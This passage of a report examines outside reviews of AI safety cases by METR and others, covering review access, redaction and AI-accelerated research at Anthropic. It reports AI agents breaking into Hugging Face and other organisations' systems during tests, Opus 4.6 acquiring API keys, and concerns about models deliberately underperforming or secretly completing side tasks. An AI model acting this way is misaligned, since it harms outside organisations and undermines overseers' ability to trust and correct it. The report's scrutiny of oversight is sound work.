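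| Reliance on product testing | Other safety-critical industries also require evidence about the developer's processes and organisation | Would apply to any safety case based only on tests of the model |

The comments in the last column are this report's own judgements. The objection about tests is fair but hard to satisfy, because the team wants proof that the model did not deliberately underperform, and nobody knows how to prove this for a model of this kind. Kelly advised using judgement about objections that no inductive argument could survive.

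The review team praised DeepMind for a clear argument, thoughtful tests that anyone can use and an unusually open account of the argument's defeaters. The team could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it purely as research. It judged the safety case by the standards for a deployment decision, which a research paper will usually not meet. Some of what the team found missing, such as a description of how Google's staff would use the model, may be in documents that DeepMind did not publish.

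DeepMind had only one opportunity to respond, late in the review. Discussion resolved around half of METR's objections to Anthropic's first report, and a longer exchange might have resolved some of the objections to DeepMind's argument too. The reviewers criticised that argument but left its conclusion open, and they did not find that Gemini 2.5 Pro schemes or could cause severe harm. In METR's May review, by contrast, METR endorsed the conclusion while rejecting the argument for it.

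### What the reviewers took on trust

DeepMind's reviewers knew little about the company beyond what it had published. METR had much better access to Anthropic but could not check everything. In 2025, one reason for trusting Opus 4 was that it was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. Anthropic supported this claim with an estimate of how much more computing had effectively gone into training the new model. METR received details of the method but could not directly verify the estimate.

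It had also wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, to check whether their answers matched. By the time the review came out, it had interviewed one, who reported nothing substantially inconsistent. If one in five of the relevant employees knew of something that contradicted Anthropic's answers, a single random interview would have an 80% chance of missing it, compared with about 11% for ten interviews.

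These interviews would mainly guard against dishonesty, but the known errors look like honest mistakes. Anthropic seems to have been mistaken about its own training when it first answered the checklist. In 2026, it privately told METR about methodological problems with a published test of whether Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out a side task. The problems had probably made the model look more capable than it was, so the correction itself was reassuring. But METR also became slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

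Readers also have to trust METR on a good deal. In March, it dropped or downgraded several objections after private correspondence with Anthropic, and readers can see these changes but not always the reasons for them. They also need to check which version of a report METR reviewed, because METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions of the Opus 4.6 report and promised another if the final public text changed materially.

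### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR began its deepest review so far in August 2026. Over about 11 weeks, it studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

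Anthropic set an early warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August, the company said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

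The estimates explain some of that caution. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in research speed, AI alone would make research about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast. That is just under the threshold, with wide uncertainty in both directions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes a firmer opinion from Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' report and thought the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

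METR also concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A reviewer who had seen only the public report would have struggled to discover this. It is the best evidence in the series that access changes the findings, although METR also had more time than before.

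### Payment, access and freedom to publish

The table compares the terms on which METR has worked with Anthropic.

| METR's work | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Unredacted report, written and spoken answers, one interview to check them | Checked it for confidential information and made no changes |
| March 2026, sabotage | Unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions | Could redact or veto; METR reworded one minor issue |
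| May 2026, automated research | Report and a non-public supplement | Could redact or veto; redacted nothing |
| September 2026, Opus 5.5 before release | Evidence that included 10 business days of testing | Could review and edit the summary; METR approved the final text |
| October 2026, misalignment | Internal risk report only | Could redact or veto; redacted nothing |
| November 2026, pace of research | Internal data and interviews over about 11 weeks | Could redact; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

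METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for this work, according to KSL, so it avoids the dependence on fees that corrupted the auditors in Gujarat. But AI companies give METR free use of their models, which it needs for its evaluations and other research, and a company that disliked a review could offer less access next time. Because METR also reviews by invitation, it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Nobody has shown that this has softened its judgements, and its May review was critical.

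Anthropic also chooses which outside reviewers to invite. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of its directors, can request an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not done so. A reviewer chosen by the trust would not owe the job to the managers who wrote the report.

Reviewers' access has varied much more than their payment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days before its release but did not try to verify whether Anthropic was complying with its own thresholds. Headline writers could describe either of these, or the 11-week investigation,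 as an independent assessment by METR.

A company's right to veto a review is a serious problem in principle, because the company could hide reviews it dislikes, as the shuttle company could with its three private assessors. Anthropic reduced this problem in March and May by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review never appeared. METR still wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

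The November report had such terms, and the dispute was then about redaction. In 2025, METR had found Anthropic's redactions small and reasonable, with few that mattered to its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It was also free to state its main conclusions about risk. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing but cannot tell whether that evidence supports the conclusions.

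Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive. He also said that publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research could help other companies go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He stressed that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions.

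His argument about risk is reasonable, because a description of how to speed up AI research would help anyone who wanted to do it. It is also convenient for a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. An outsider cannot separate the two motives, but a second reviewer with the same access could check METR's reading of the evidence without publishing that evidence. Anthropic has separately committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Jurkovic and colleagues expected their own future reviews to have different terms.

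Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Reviewing several companies on the same terms would help readers judge whether a critical review is due to a weak argument or a demanding reviewer.

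### Unauthorised actions by AI agents

From July 2026, developers disclosed several cases of AI agents acting without authorisation. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that some of its models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, had breached three organisations during tests that its staff or contractors had set up wrongly.

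The disclosed breaches do not show that METR's earlier reviews were wrong. Those reviews covered Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.6, and the breaches involved other models. METR had also agreed only that the risk of catastrophe was very low. A break-in during a test is a serious failure, but a model can cause one without having hidden goals or contributing to a catastrophe.

The breaches matter more to claims about later models. Anthropic argued in its Opus 4.6 report that its conclusion would also cover similar models in the near future if certain conditions still held, and METR mostly agreed. Anyone who relied on that argument for Opus 4.7 should now ask whether the conditions held and whether they were the right ones.

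The incidents also fit some doubts reviewers had already recorded. METR's list of misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 included a tendency to acquire API keys, the codes that give programs access to online services. METR had also warned of similar behaviour that nobody had detected yet. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had described a pathway in which human error creates unsafe working conditions that a model then exploits. A badly configured test is a good example of such an error. Both warnings were too general to count as predictions of these breaches, but they support the argument that a developer's procedures need review as well as its models.

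The delay before disclosure weakens one part of METR's reasoning. In March, METR drew some confidence from weeks of public use without major incidents. Anthropic disclosed the breaches at the end of July, but the tests involved went back to April. For about three months, an outsider could have looked for reports of such breaches, found none and felt reassured. METR had recognized the general problem in its first review, when it advised Anthropic to put more effort into finding and documenting incidents and to share the records with reviewers.
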